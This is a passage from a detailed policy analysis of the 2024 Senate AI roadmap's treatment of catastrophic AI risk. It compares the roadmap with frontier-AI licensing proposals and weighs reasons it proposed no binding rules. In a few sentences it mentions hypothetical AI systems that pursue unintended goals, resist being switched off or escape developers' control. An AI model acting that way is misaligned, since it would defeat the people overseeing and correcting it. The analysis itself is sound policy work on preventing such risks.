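"Catastrophic" and "existential" each appear once in the roadmap's 31 pages, both in the same sentence on page 30, in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's summary of the eighth forum. "Doomsday scenarios" appears twice, in that summary and in the introduction, where it comes last in a list of possible risks, after changes to the workforce, the law and national security. "Extinction", "loss of control", "superintelligence" and "alignment" do not appear, although "alignment" was in the eighth forum's title before the working group chose a milder one.

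The roadmap is much more specific about the misuse of AI than about loss of control. It states that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons", but no sentence describes a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or that resists being switched off. It mentions "long-term risks" and "severe harm", and uses the abbreviation AGI six times. The closest it comes to describing loss of control is a reference to "the risks that AGI development would pose", which it does not explain. It also does not explain the fears about AI itself that Bengio and Russell raised at the eighth forum.

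### How the senators summarised the eighth forum

In its five-sentence summary, the working group reports that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophic and existential risk, with some "very optimistic" and others "quite concerned". They agreed on the need for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk, which Titus had requested in writing. Several wanted to keep working on existing harms and thought this would also help with long-term ones, as Bell had argued. Participants "mostly agreed" that managing risk would take more research and collaboration.

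This is consistent with the written statements, but it leaves out every proposal for a law and every objection to one. Lack of space does not fully explain the omission, because the equally short summary of the fourth forum, on high-impact uses of AI, includes a suggestion to test such systems before deployment for effects on civil rights and public safety. Haven and the safety advocates made similar requests in writing at the eighth forum.

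The summary also differs from what Schumer said on the day. In his closing statement, he listed enforced guardrails and faster alignment research among the points on which he thought everyone could agree, but the summary includes neither. The word "guardrails" appears three times in the roadmap, twice about health care and once about the first forum. Perhaps Schumer overstated the agreement in the room, or perhaps the four senators could agree on less than he was willing to say alone, but the public record does not settle the question.

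### What each item would require

The table lists the roadmap's main items related to catastrophic risk, none of which has a deadline. In most of them, the working group "encourages the relevant committees" to act but doesn't name the committees.

| Item | Verb | Who would act | Duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing systems and holding back those that fail industry standards | "encourages" | Companies | No |
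| A risk regime based on capabilities | "consider" | Committees | Only if Congress passed one |
| Methods and standards for testing, auditing and security | "support" | Committees | No, except perhaps through federal contracts |
| Open and closed release of models | "investigate" | Committees | No |
| When to require pre-deployment evaluation | "develop an analytical framework" | Committees | Only after a further law |
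| A centre for sharing information about AI risks | "explore whether there is a need" | Committees | No |
| Proxy measures of capability | "explore" | Committees | No |
| Research on AI risks | "develop legislation" | Committees | No |
| Liability for harm to consumers | "consider whether there is a need" | Committees | Only if the law changed |
| AGI | "define", "characterize", "develop an appropriate policy framework" | Committees | No |
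| AI and bioweapons | "consider" the advice of two commissions | Committees | No |
| Security mechanisms on AI chips | "investigate" | Committees | No |
| Export controls on powerful AI systems | "develop a framework" | Committees | Only after a further rule |
| Classifying the most dangerous systems | "develop a framework" | Committees | Only after a further rule |
| AI Safety Institute | "funding" | Appropriations Committee | No |
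| Assessing CBRN threats that AI makes worse | "supports funding" | Congress, then agencies | No |

### "Safeguarding Against AI Risks"

Only one of these items is addressed directly to companies. The working group encouraged them to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), a summary on the legal site Lawfare, says the group "insists on" testing, but a company that did no testing would not have broken any rule.

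Relying on industry standards is a further weakness because the industry writes them itself. For catastrophic risk, there was no shared standard that a system could fail, only individual companies' policies. The senators seem to have known this, because they also asked committees to support the "development and standardization" of testing methods.

The senators were more definite about how to decide which systems any rules should cover. They noted that experts had proposed sorting systems by technical measures, such as compute or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or by how people use them. Bengio had suggested the first approach and Ng the second. The working group instead asked committees to consider a capabilities-based risk regime, in which the rules depend on what a model can do. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person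 through making a pathogen, stricter rules would apply regardless of the model's size or intended product.

Regulating models by their capabilities would cover the small but dangerous models that Ng said a compute threshold would miss, and it could apply to a model in the laboratory, before anyone had built a product with it. Anthropic and OpenAI were already organising their own policies in a similar way. But this approach depends on tests, which can miss a dangerous ability. Developers also cannot test a model before it exists, so capability rules alone could not provide the checkpoint that Bengio wanted before full training.

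The working group allowed for part of this problem by asking committees to explore using "proxy metrics" in the interim where tests could not measure capabilities directly. The senators did not name a proxy, but compute is the obvious candidate, and Bengio had proposed it for much the same purpose. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, told Frazier that she liked the focus on capabilities over proxies such as compute. The senators shared that preference, but their wording also allowed a compute threshold.

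The senators also wanted the regime to follow the latest research and allow regular updates. Congress rarely amends a technical law every few months, so in practice an agency would have to do the updating, but the senators did not propose one. They said the regime should protect companies' proprietary information and allow innovation to continue, but they set no limit on how much risk a company could impose on the public. The protection for proprietary information could hinder outside testers, who may need access to parts of a model that its developer wants to keep secret.

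On testing methods, the senators listed several for committees to support:

- red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave
- sandboxes and testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying systems out
- auditing standards
- bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws
- standards for physical security and cybersecurity

They suggested using federal procurement to encourage these. Their firmest statement on testing, in the section on high-impact uses, is that the government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of the AI it buys. Such a condition can bind a company through its contract, without a new regulator. However, a developer could avoid it by not selling a system to the government, and it would not cover a dangerous model that a company was using only in its own laboratory.

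The senators left the question of open-source models to the committees, asking them to investigate the policy implications of the whole range of options, from closed to fully open. When he closed the eighth forum, Schumer had suggested that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, provided that the leading companies became more open, which was closer to Casado's view than to Bengio's. The roadmap includes neither that suggestion nor a warning about dangerous models that nobody can withdraw once released.

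The centre for sharing information would be an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. The senators suggested only exploring whether one was needed. Companies in industries such as banking and electricity already use ISACs to warn each other about cyberattacks, and membership is generally voluntary. An ISAC for AI would connect developers with the federal government and help it monitor risks. It could spread a warning quickly if a company chose to give one. Mandatory incident reporting is meant for the harder case, in which a company has discovered something embarrassing and would prefer to say nothing.

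Only one item in this section calls for legislation. The bill would support research on the risks from various AI capabilities and give developers and users the tools to manage those risks.

The roadmap covers liability, which Bourgon had raised, in a separate section on privacy. The working group asked committees to consider whether developers needed new or clearer standards for "harm to consumers". That phrase fits a faulty product better than a pandemic, since most victims of an AI-designed virus would not be customers of the company whose model helped make it.

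### From the testing clause to an enforceable rule

The working group came closest to the safety advocates' main request in its clause on pre-deployment evaluation. It asked committees to develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" to evaluate models before deployment.

Suppose a company has trained a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and plans to release it. Before this clause could lead to a rule that stopped the release, people would have to make at least ten decisions:

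1. A committee takes up the subject. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST, but the committees on homeland security, the armed services and the judiciary could each claim a part.
2. The committee decides which dangers count and how to detect them. For the virus, it would have to say how much help is too much.
3. It concludes that some models do warrant a requirement. A framework could equally conclude that none does yet.
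4. A senator drafts a bill that says which developers it covers and what counts as deployment. A company might use a model internally for months before releasing it.
5. The drafters choose who will do the testing: the developer, an independent auditor or the government.
6. They decide what happens to a model with dangerous results.
7. They give an agency the power to enforce the rule, and set penalties.
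8. The committee, the full Senate and the House pass the bill, and the president signs it.
9. Congress appropriates money for the agency to do the work.
10. The agency writes the detailed rules and defends them against any challenge in court.

The decision about what to do with dangerous results is easy to overlook. If the law required only an evaluation, a company could learn from the tests that its model helps people make viruses and release it anyway. The proof of safety that Bengio and Russell wanted would have closed this gap.

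Someone else might divide the work into eight steps or fifteen. Any regulatory law has to get through Congress and an agency, but the senators could have given their opinion on many of the earlier choices. Bourgon's interim proposal for mandatory testing, for example, had already specified who would arrange the tests and which body would see the results.

According to Frazier, Schumer told critics that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, not to be legislation. That explains why it contains no draft bill, but not why the senators were more definite on other subjects. They asked Congress to pass a specific bill, the CREATE AI Act. They also supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed issues it should address, such as data security and data brokers.

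### AGI, powerful systems and weapons

The roadmap uses "AGI" six times, all in the national security section. The working group recognised that AGI was highly uncertain and had no agreed definition. Committees were to define it with the help of experts, estimate how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy framework "based on that analysis".

Wanting a definition before writing a law is reasonable, but the roadmap also makes policy wait for an estimate of the risk. Answers to Schumer's p(doom) question in December had ranged from zero to double digits, so a committee that waited for an agreed figure might still have no policy when someone built AGI. Omaar had wanted a specialised institute for similar work, but the senators gave the job to committees, which have small staffs and no laboratories. The item is only slightly longer than the next one, on using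 AI to manage space debris.

In a separate item, the senators acknowledged that intelligence agencies were already monitoring rival countries' work on AGI, and asked committees to consider legislation to strengthen that monitoring. This was less ambitious than the national centre that Hannas and Chang had requested, and it is not known whether their statement influenced the roadmap's wording.

Two further items could have led to strict controls on private companies. One was a framework for determining "when, or if" the government should place export controls on powerful AI systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Controls on the systems themselves could limit who abroad may obtain a model, and might make it illegal to release one for public download.

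The other was a framework for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified. The working group suggested the Department of Energy's handling of Restricted Data as a model. Restricted Data is a category in American law that includes information about the design of nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person does not work for the government. Under the same principle, a company could finish training an AI model and find that it could not legally sell the model or show it to most of its staff. This is probably the most drastic idea in the roadmap, and the senators did not discuss how it would affect the industry they wanted to promote.

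The senators wanted committees to investigate whether BIS needed new powers, including whether it was feasible to put security mechanisms on advanced AI chips. Such a mechanism might report a chip's location or stop it working for an unauthorised user. Location reports would make Bourgon's chip registry easier to maintain, but the roadmap does not propose a registry. It supports better software and enough staff for BIS, and more help from other agencies in monitoring compliance. Bourgon's request for more money to fight smuggling is therefore one of the few from the safety advocates that the senators largely adopted.

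The senators asked committees to consider what two national commissions, one on biotechnology and one on AI, had recommended on biological weapons, including how to keep adversaries from acquiring the means for an AI-enhanced weapons programme. They also supported funding for several departments to assess and reduce CBRN threats, and for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to build tools for evaluating models. Another funding item covers both advances in "AI-augmented chemical and biological synthesis" and safeguards against dangerous pathogens. The senators did not say whether those safeguards should include the screening of DNA orders that Titus had supported.

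Most of these measures would keep something dangerous away from a foreign adversary. They could reduce the risk of misuse, and better security would also make a model harder to steal. They would do little about a system that escaped its developers' control inside an American laboratory, because neither secrecy nor an export ban changes the system's goals. International agreements might help, and Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had all asked for them. The working group wanted federal agencies to have the authority to pursue agreements on AI with allies and partners, but did not say what they should cover.

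### Money for safety, and the $32 billion

The working group asked for money for the AI Safety Institute without saying how much. The same item covers NIST's other AI work and its building maintenance backlog. Earlier in 2024, Congress had provided up to $10 million to set up the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The three members of the working group other than Schumer had already joined Cantwell in writing to the Appropriations Committee to support that initial funding, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

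They did not ask Congress to establish it in law. A bill that Cantwell and Young had introduced that April, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have done so, but the roadmap cites only the bill's section on prize competitions.

The only sum of money in the body of the roadmap is "at least $32 billion per year" for "(non-defense) AI innovation". The working group "encourages" the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to reach that level "as soon as possible", and asks the committee to prepare an emergency spending bill to fill the gap in the meantime. The request is still not binding, but it specifies a committee and an amount, so anyone could check later whether Congress had met it, which isn't possible with a request to explore proxy metrics.

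The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt. In its 2021 final report, the commission proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year. The chapter *Accelerating AI Innovation* gives a baseline of $1 billion in fiscal year 2020, which would reach $32 billion in 2025 if doubled annually. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* instead starts with $2 billion in 2022 and reaches $32 billion in 2026. The commission described all its figures as initial estimates. The $32 billion is therefore a growth target rather than the total cost of particular projects.

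The roadmap's appendix repeats the last three steps ($8 billion for 2024, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion for 2026) and extends the final amount to later years. According to the working group, everyone at the second forum, on innovation, agreed the government should spend at least this much. The 21 attendees included Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director.

Actual spending was far behind schedule by then. The table compares the schedule with the annual figures from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and with the later request in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

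| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Federal figure for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion spent |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.0 billion enacted |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion requested |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion requested |

When the roadmap came out, the senators were asking for more than ten times the current budget, and for a broader purpose than the commission had proposed. The commission's figure was for research and development, whereas the senators wrote "innovation", and their priorities for the emergency money include election security grants and new computer systems for federal agencies.

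More public research could have reduced catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that companies invest too little in work that benefits everyone but earns them little in the short term, such as interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. The working group listed transparency, explainability and security among the research topics to fund, alongside robotics and advanced computing, but did not reserve any of the $32 billion for safety.

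NSCAI's own research priorities included better ways to predict and control what AI systems do and to assess their risks. They also included systems that could act with less human supervision, and research "toward more general AI". Because the budget wasn't divided among these priorities, it could have paid for making AGI safer or for building it sooner. NSCAI also recommended $25 million for NIST's AI testbeds and $1.2 million for independent centres to test AI systems used in national security. The senators cited the $32 billion but left out those two figures.

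## Why the roadmap proposed no binding rules for frontier AI

When the roadmap came out, six senators outside the working group (three Republicans, two Democrats and one independent) had already proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, and an advocacy group had drafted a complete bill. The working group therefore had examples of binding oversight to draw on, some of them bipartisan.

The likely reasons the roadmap proposed no binding rules are how the working group operated, the approaching election, industry lobbying, and doubts about the danger. These are hard to separate because any one of them could have led to much the same document.

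### The options senators already had

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a licensing framework on 8 September 2023, five days before the first Insight Forum. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). On 16 April 2024, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King sent another framework to the leaders of the working group. It was the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office.

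A week earlier, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that worked to reduce catastrophic risk, had announced its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Center for AI Policy, 2024). Outsiders write model legislation in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce it as a bill.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcing body |
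|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Building a "sophisticated" general-purpose model such as GPT-4, or a model for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Register and hold a licence, which depends on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting | A new independent oversight body |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the model is general-purpose or for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Notify the overseer before training, add safeguards, and get a licence before release | Undecided: a body drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency |
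| Center for AI Policy | Training with at least 10²⁴ operations; stricter duties for models that have dangerous capabilities or are near the frontier | Monthly tests in the middle tier; permits for hardware, training, possession and deployment above it | A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration |

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework is the broadest and the least exact. The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office would let the oversight body audit companies and let people harmed by AI sue. It does not define "sophisticated" or specify which test result would make a company lose its licence.

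Romney's group proposed duties for each stage of a model's life. According to AGORA's text of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and protect their models from theft. A low-risk model might get a licence for open-source release, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) came from President Biden's executive order, and the senators expected it to cover only models not yet built.

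The licence would depend only on safeguards against those four threats. Bourgon's institute welcomed the framework in *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (MIRI, 2024), but asked the senators to cover loss of control as well as misuse. Without that change, developers might still have qualified for a licence to release a system they could not reliably control.

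The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the Center for AI Policy's bill section by section in *RTFB*. Under the bill, a developer in the middle tier would register its training plan in advance, and would have to stop and report if its model scored 80 per cent on any of certain benchmarks. For more dangerous models, officials would score each permit application on many factors, including the applicant's reputation, using criteria that they would mostly write themselves. Mowshowitz sympathised with the aim but worried that officials could favour insiders, and that a company might pay for an expensive training run and then be unable to release the result. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", the legal term for the government blocking speech in advance.

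None of the three proposals was ready to become law. Romney's group had not chosen an agency, Blumenthal and Hawley had left the key terms undefined, and the Center's bill came from outside Congress. But the working group could have backed licensing without a finished text, as it did with a comprehensive privacy law.

### Consensus and the committees

Schumer gave his own reasons on the Senate floor on the day of the release. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he said that "it's the committees that do the legislating", and that he hoped they would pass some bills by the end of the year. He also cited the need for humility, because Congress has long experience with health and defence but almost none with AI. He thought compromise was better than getting nothing done, since nothing passes without both parties.

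Deference to committees doesn't explain why the roadmap was firmer on research computing and privacy than on frontier models.

The four senators' need to agree explains more. Jalonick (2024) reported that they had sometimes disagreed but wanted to find consensus. Because all four had to sign the document, any one of them could in effect veto a proposal, and Young had little interest in new rules. He told Politico that as people learned more about AI models, they became more comfortable that "the steps our government has already taken are by-and-large appropriate". The main step on frontier models was Biden's executive order, which Bourgon had criticized for not clearly requiring safety tests. If Young thought the order was enough, the group could not have endorsed licensing.

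That is an inference, since nobody has described a meeting at which one of the four proposed licensing and another refused. It may also be that nobody proposed it. When Schumer listed risks in his floor speech, he named bias, lost jobs, invasion of privacy, damage to elections and the concerns of creative workers. He did not mention bioweapons, AGI or any kind of catastrophe, though he had raised all three at the eighth forum. He may have been choosing subjects on which a bill had a chance of passing, but the speech does not suggest that he had fought for frontier rules and lost.

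Schumer gave The New York Times another reason, according to Fortune (2024): "It's very hard to do regulations because AI is changing too quickly." Yet in the floor speech he urged Congress to act quickly because the gap between the technology and the law grows the longer it waits. Both rival proposals from that April allowed for rapid change. Romney's group proposed regular reviews of its compute threshold, and the Center for AI Policy's bill required a review of its thresholds every year. Rapid change is therefore a reason to let an agency update the rules, though this would give it the kind of discretion that worried Mowshowitz.

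### The election-year calendar

The roadmap came out less than six months before the November 2024 election. Any bill not passed before the new Congress met in January would lapse. A week before the release, Young was asked at an AI expo whether Congress would pass a big AI regulatory bill, and he answered "Not in the really near term", according to The Washington Times (2024). Jalonick reported that any AI law would be hard to pass in an election year with a divided Congress.

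The legislative calendar made a law unlikely in 2024, but it is a weaker explanation for why the roadmap recommended none. A recommendation requires no Senate floor time, and Schumer described the roadmap's priorities as meant for "this Congress and beyond". The senators could have endorsed licensing for a later Congress, just as they asked for spending that Congress had no realistic chance of approving that year.

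Committees could also move quickly when they wanted to. On the day of the release, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on deceptive AI in elections. The election gave those bills an obvious deadline, though they still needed to pass the full Senate and the House. But Blumenthal and Hawley's framework had been public for eight months, and the election was far off for most of that time.

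The senators might also have avoided a controversial proposal for fear of losing voters or donors. Heinrich was the only one of the four up for re-election that November, although Schumer had a majority to defend. None has said publicly that the election changed what they recommended.

### The lobbying campaign

In May 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign against strict rules for frontier models. IBM and Meta led it, and other members included the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI companies, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would cause America to lose its lead to China. Politico reported that the campaign had already led key lawmakers to tone down their warnings.

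Casado, of Andreessen Horowitz, had made much the same argument at the eighth forum, and Meta's chief executive had attended the first, so the companies reached the working group through its own forums as well as through lobbyists. But Politico's main examples of lawmakers who had changed their minds, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, were in the House and had no part in writing the roadmap.

Lobbying on AI had grown. In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) searched federal disclosure forms for keywords related to AI. They found that between 262 and 297 organisations lobbied on the subject each year from 2019 to 2022, and that the number doubled in 2023. The totals in circulation vary because they count different things.

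| What it counts | 2022 | 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings of a client and a lobbyist | 1,552 | 3,410 | Cheng and Tanglis |
| Individual lobbyists | not given | 2,136 | Cheng and Tanglis |
| Organisations, including those lobbying on related subjects such as self-driving cars | 272 | 566 | Cheng and Tanglis |
| Organisations lobbying on AI | under 160, from the reported growth rate | 460 | OpenSecrets |

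The 3,410 lobbyists people often cite were 2,136 separate people, because the higher figure would count someone who worked for both Apple and Oracle twice. The OpenSecrets figure comes from ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, and it probably differs from 566 because Public Citizen searched more widely.

Of the 3,410 pairings, 3,314 involved lobbying the Senate. About 85 per cent represented corporations or their trade groups, which is good evidence that senators heard from business far more than from anybody else.

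Lobbying counts are poor evidence of what businesses asked for. The second-largest lobbying client was Intuit, which sells tax software, and the top ten included General Motors and a property insurers' association. These clients may have had no opinion on whether a frontier model should need a licence. The $957 million spent in 2023 by groups that lobbied on AI covers their lobbying on every subject. The counts also leave out whatever executives told senators directly.

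The technology companies did not all want the same thing. Microsoft had 60 lobbyists working on AI, the third-largest number. Its president, Brad Smith, had called Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It would therefore be a mistake to count all 60 as opponents of binding oversight, though Smith's public praise does not show what Microsoft's lobbyists said in private about the details.

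Much of the lobbying was explaining the technology. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, told the Associated Press that Congress was "an open door" on AI because members wanted to learn. Don Beyer, a House Democrat from Virginia, said the constant message was not to copy the European Union, which had just passed a broad AI law.

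Safety advocates used the same method. Varun Krovi, who ran government relations for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, called it "incredibly powerful" because a lobbyist who only answers technical questions builds trust without asking for a vote. But safety advocates were far outnumbered. Tegmark compared an academic's position to trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

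Lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press that the industry's campaign had worked, citing the lack of progress on any bill to regulate AI. That lack of progress proves little by itself, because most bills on any subject fail, including bills that nobody lobbies against.

### Funded fellows in Senate offices

Seven months before its account of the IBM and Meta campaign, Politico had reported on influence from the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

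Critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also feared that a focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from regulating present harms. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In 2024, Ted Cruz made a similar complaint about funded fellows in federal agencies, the Washington Examiner later reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

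The case for the fellowships is that Congress lacks technical staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trained and placed fellows with initial funding from Open Philanthropy, said it wanted to bring people with technical knowledge into government, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Lazzaro noted that the arrangement was legal. It was also not unique to one side of the debate. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were supporting congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a story that Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* summarised. A senator's office that wanted expert help would have had trouble finding any that was not funded by an interested party.

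Three of the roadmap's four signatories had an Open Philanthropy fellow, but the roadmap was much weaker than would be expected if those fellows had controlled their senators' positions on frontier AI. Blumenthal also had a fellow, and he proposed licensing, so having a fellow was a poor guide to what a senator would support. The fellows could still have had a smaller effect, perhaps on the wording about capabilities and testing, but nobody has published drafts that would show who wrote what.

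The critics' fear that long-term risks would distract from present harms only partly fits the outcome. The roadmap was weak on binding rules for present harms, but it was no stronger on rules for long-term harms.

### Doubts about the danger

Some lawmakers said they had considered the warnings and found them too vague to legislate on. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. By May 2024 he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and had changed his view. He told Politico that perhaps people should be scared, but that before writing a law he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

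Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the task force, had told Politico in April that licensing frontier AI was "the wrong path". He thought his colleagues had become more realistic. He said AI could do serious damage, but not through "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

This was a defensible reading of the evidence in early 2024. Even Casagrande and Bengio, who took the dangers seriously, had admitted in December 2023 that the evidence was incomplete. Young, the only member of the working group to express this view, put it more mildly, saying that people grew more comfortable as they learned more.

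Still, Obernolte was rejecting a caricature, since none of the written statements at the eighth forum depended on an army of robots. A person can find Bengio's account of loss of control far-fetched and still worry about a model that helps someone make a virus. Romney's group had also answered Lieu's question fairly directly a month earlier, by naming four threats and proposing a licence that depended on safeguards against them. But the group could not prove that models would soon make those threats much worse.

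Obernolte's opposition to federal oversight did not last either. In 2026 he proposed it himself in *The FRONTIER Act*, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Romney's group, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

### Telling the explanations apart

The best-supported explanation is that the four senators wanted a document they could all sign, and at least one of them was on record as broadly satisfied with what the government had already done. Neither factor would have been enough alone. Romney, Reed, Moran and King also had to agree across party lines, and they agreed on licensing. And if the roadmap had needed the support of only a majority of its four senators, one sceptic could not have blocked it.

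The calendar probably reinforced this. Congress had little time to pass anything before the election, so Schumer had good reason to favour subjects on which committees already agreed, and not to risk the group's unity over a licensing requirement that would not come to a vote by then.

The effect of lobbying is harder to determine because lobbying works largely through persuasion. Obernolte spoke to Politico after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He may have adopted their argument, or already agreed with it and welcomed their support. A lobbyist can also be right. If Casado convinced a senator that licensing would entrench the largest companies, that senator would have been responding to a serious argument as well as to an interested party. The public record shows a large effort to influence Congress, but it does not connect any particular meeting to a choice in the roadmap.

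Earlier drafts of the roadmap would be the most useful evidence. If one contained a licensing proposal that was later removed, the date of the removal and any comments beside it might show whether a colleague, a company or a committee chair had objected. If no draft contained one, the senators' own priorities would explain its absence better than late pressure would. The group's reply to Romney's letter, if it sent one, could show whether the four senators rejected licensing on its merits or left it for a committee. Office calendars and lobbyists' memos would help distinguish industry pressure from the senators' own doubts, especially if a memo's wording appeared in a later draft.

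Outsiders are unlikely to see most of this soon. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from federal agencies, does not apply to Congress, and senators decide when to make their own papers public.

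## How safety advocates and others judged the roadmap

Safety advocates disagreed about whether the roadmap was a failure or a modest success. Most civil rights and accountability groups condemned it, while technology companies and their trade associations generally praised it. Several opponents of AI regulation took it as a sign that federal policymakers were losing interest in catastrophic risk.

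### The critics among safety advocates

The Center for AI Policy was the harshest critic. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the senators' roadmap "has no destination". He complained that after a year of listening sessions they had no draft bill and had merely urged Congress to "analyze" the risks. He reminded Schumer that Schumer had said a year earlier that the approach to AI "must be fast-moving".

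Green-Lowe was comparing the roadmap with his group's model bill, and almost any advisory document would look empty beside it. He was unfair to the roadmap as a whole, since the senators endorsed the CREATE AI Act, but he had a point about catastrophic risk.

Max Tegmark, who had attended the second forum, responded for the Future of Life Institute in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). He applauded the four senators for taking an important step towards legislation and welcomed their recognition of the risks from AGI. But he said the United States was far behind Europe and needed "commonsense regulation". He added that OpenAI and Google had both released new models that week without meaningful oversight, although their heads had said that more advanced AI could cause human extinction.

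Tegmark gave the senators too much credit on AGI. They had asked committees to estimate how large its risks would be, but had not said that the risks were large.

On 17 June 2024 his institute's policy staff published a longer response, *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). They called the roadmap "a significant achievement in bipartisan consensus" but thought it lacked urgency. They feared that committees would take so long to develop frameworks that any law would come too late, especially since the November election might change the Senate's priorities and members. So they wrote proposals for the committees to use. The table compares some of these with the senators' requests.

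| Subject | What the senators asked committees to do | What the institute proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Work out when to require it | Independent audits and a licence for the most advanced systems |
| AGI | Define it, estimate the risks, then develop a policy | Regulate advanced general-purpose systems without waiting for a definition |
| Information-sharing centre | Explore whether there is a need for one | Create one and make developers send it documentation |
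| Liability | Consider whether the law needs new standards | Strict liability for the most advanced systems |
| Open models | Investigate the policy implications | Compulsory testing, and a legal duty to take reasonable measures against retraining for illegal uses |
| Export controls on AI systems | Develop a framework for when, or if, to impose them | Pass the ENFORCE Act, a House bill on such controls, without a loophole for openly published models |
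| Security mechanisms on chips | Investigate whether they are feasible | Require secure chips for training advanced systems |

Under the licensing proposal, a developer would have to prove that an advanced system was safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. Auditors employed or accredited by the government could block its release. The institute also wanted a central federal authority for such systems, possibly housed at first in the Commerce or Energy Department. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The institute thought this fair because nobody can foresee all the risks of the most advanced systems, so reasonable care cannot remove them.

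The institute's staff had a good answer to the senators' plan to define AGI first. They argued that risk rises gradually with a system's abilities, so Congress could regulate the most capable systems while experts were still arguing about the definition.

The Future of Life Institute's licensing thresholds were less convincing. A system would need a licence if it passed any one of several limits, such as 10²⁵ operations of training compute, 100 billion parameters, or 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data. In a footnote to the PDF version, *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), the institute explained that it had set the compute figure to match the European Union's AI Act, and that this figure would cover fewer than ten existing systems. But the data threshold would have covered many more. Meta had trained even the smallest version of Llama 3, a free model it released that April,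 on about 15 trillion tokens. Taken literally, the proposal would have required a licence for a model that runs on a good laptop, the sort of result Casado and Ng had warned about.

### The case for calling it a win

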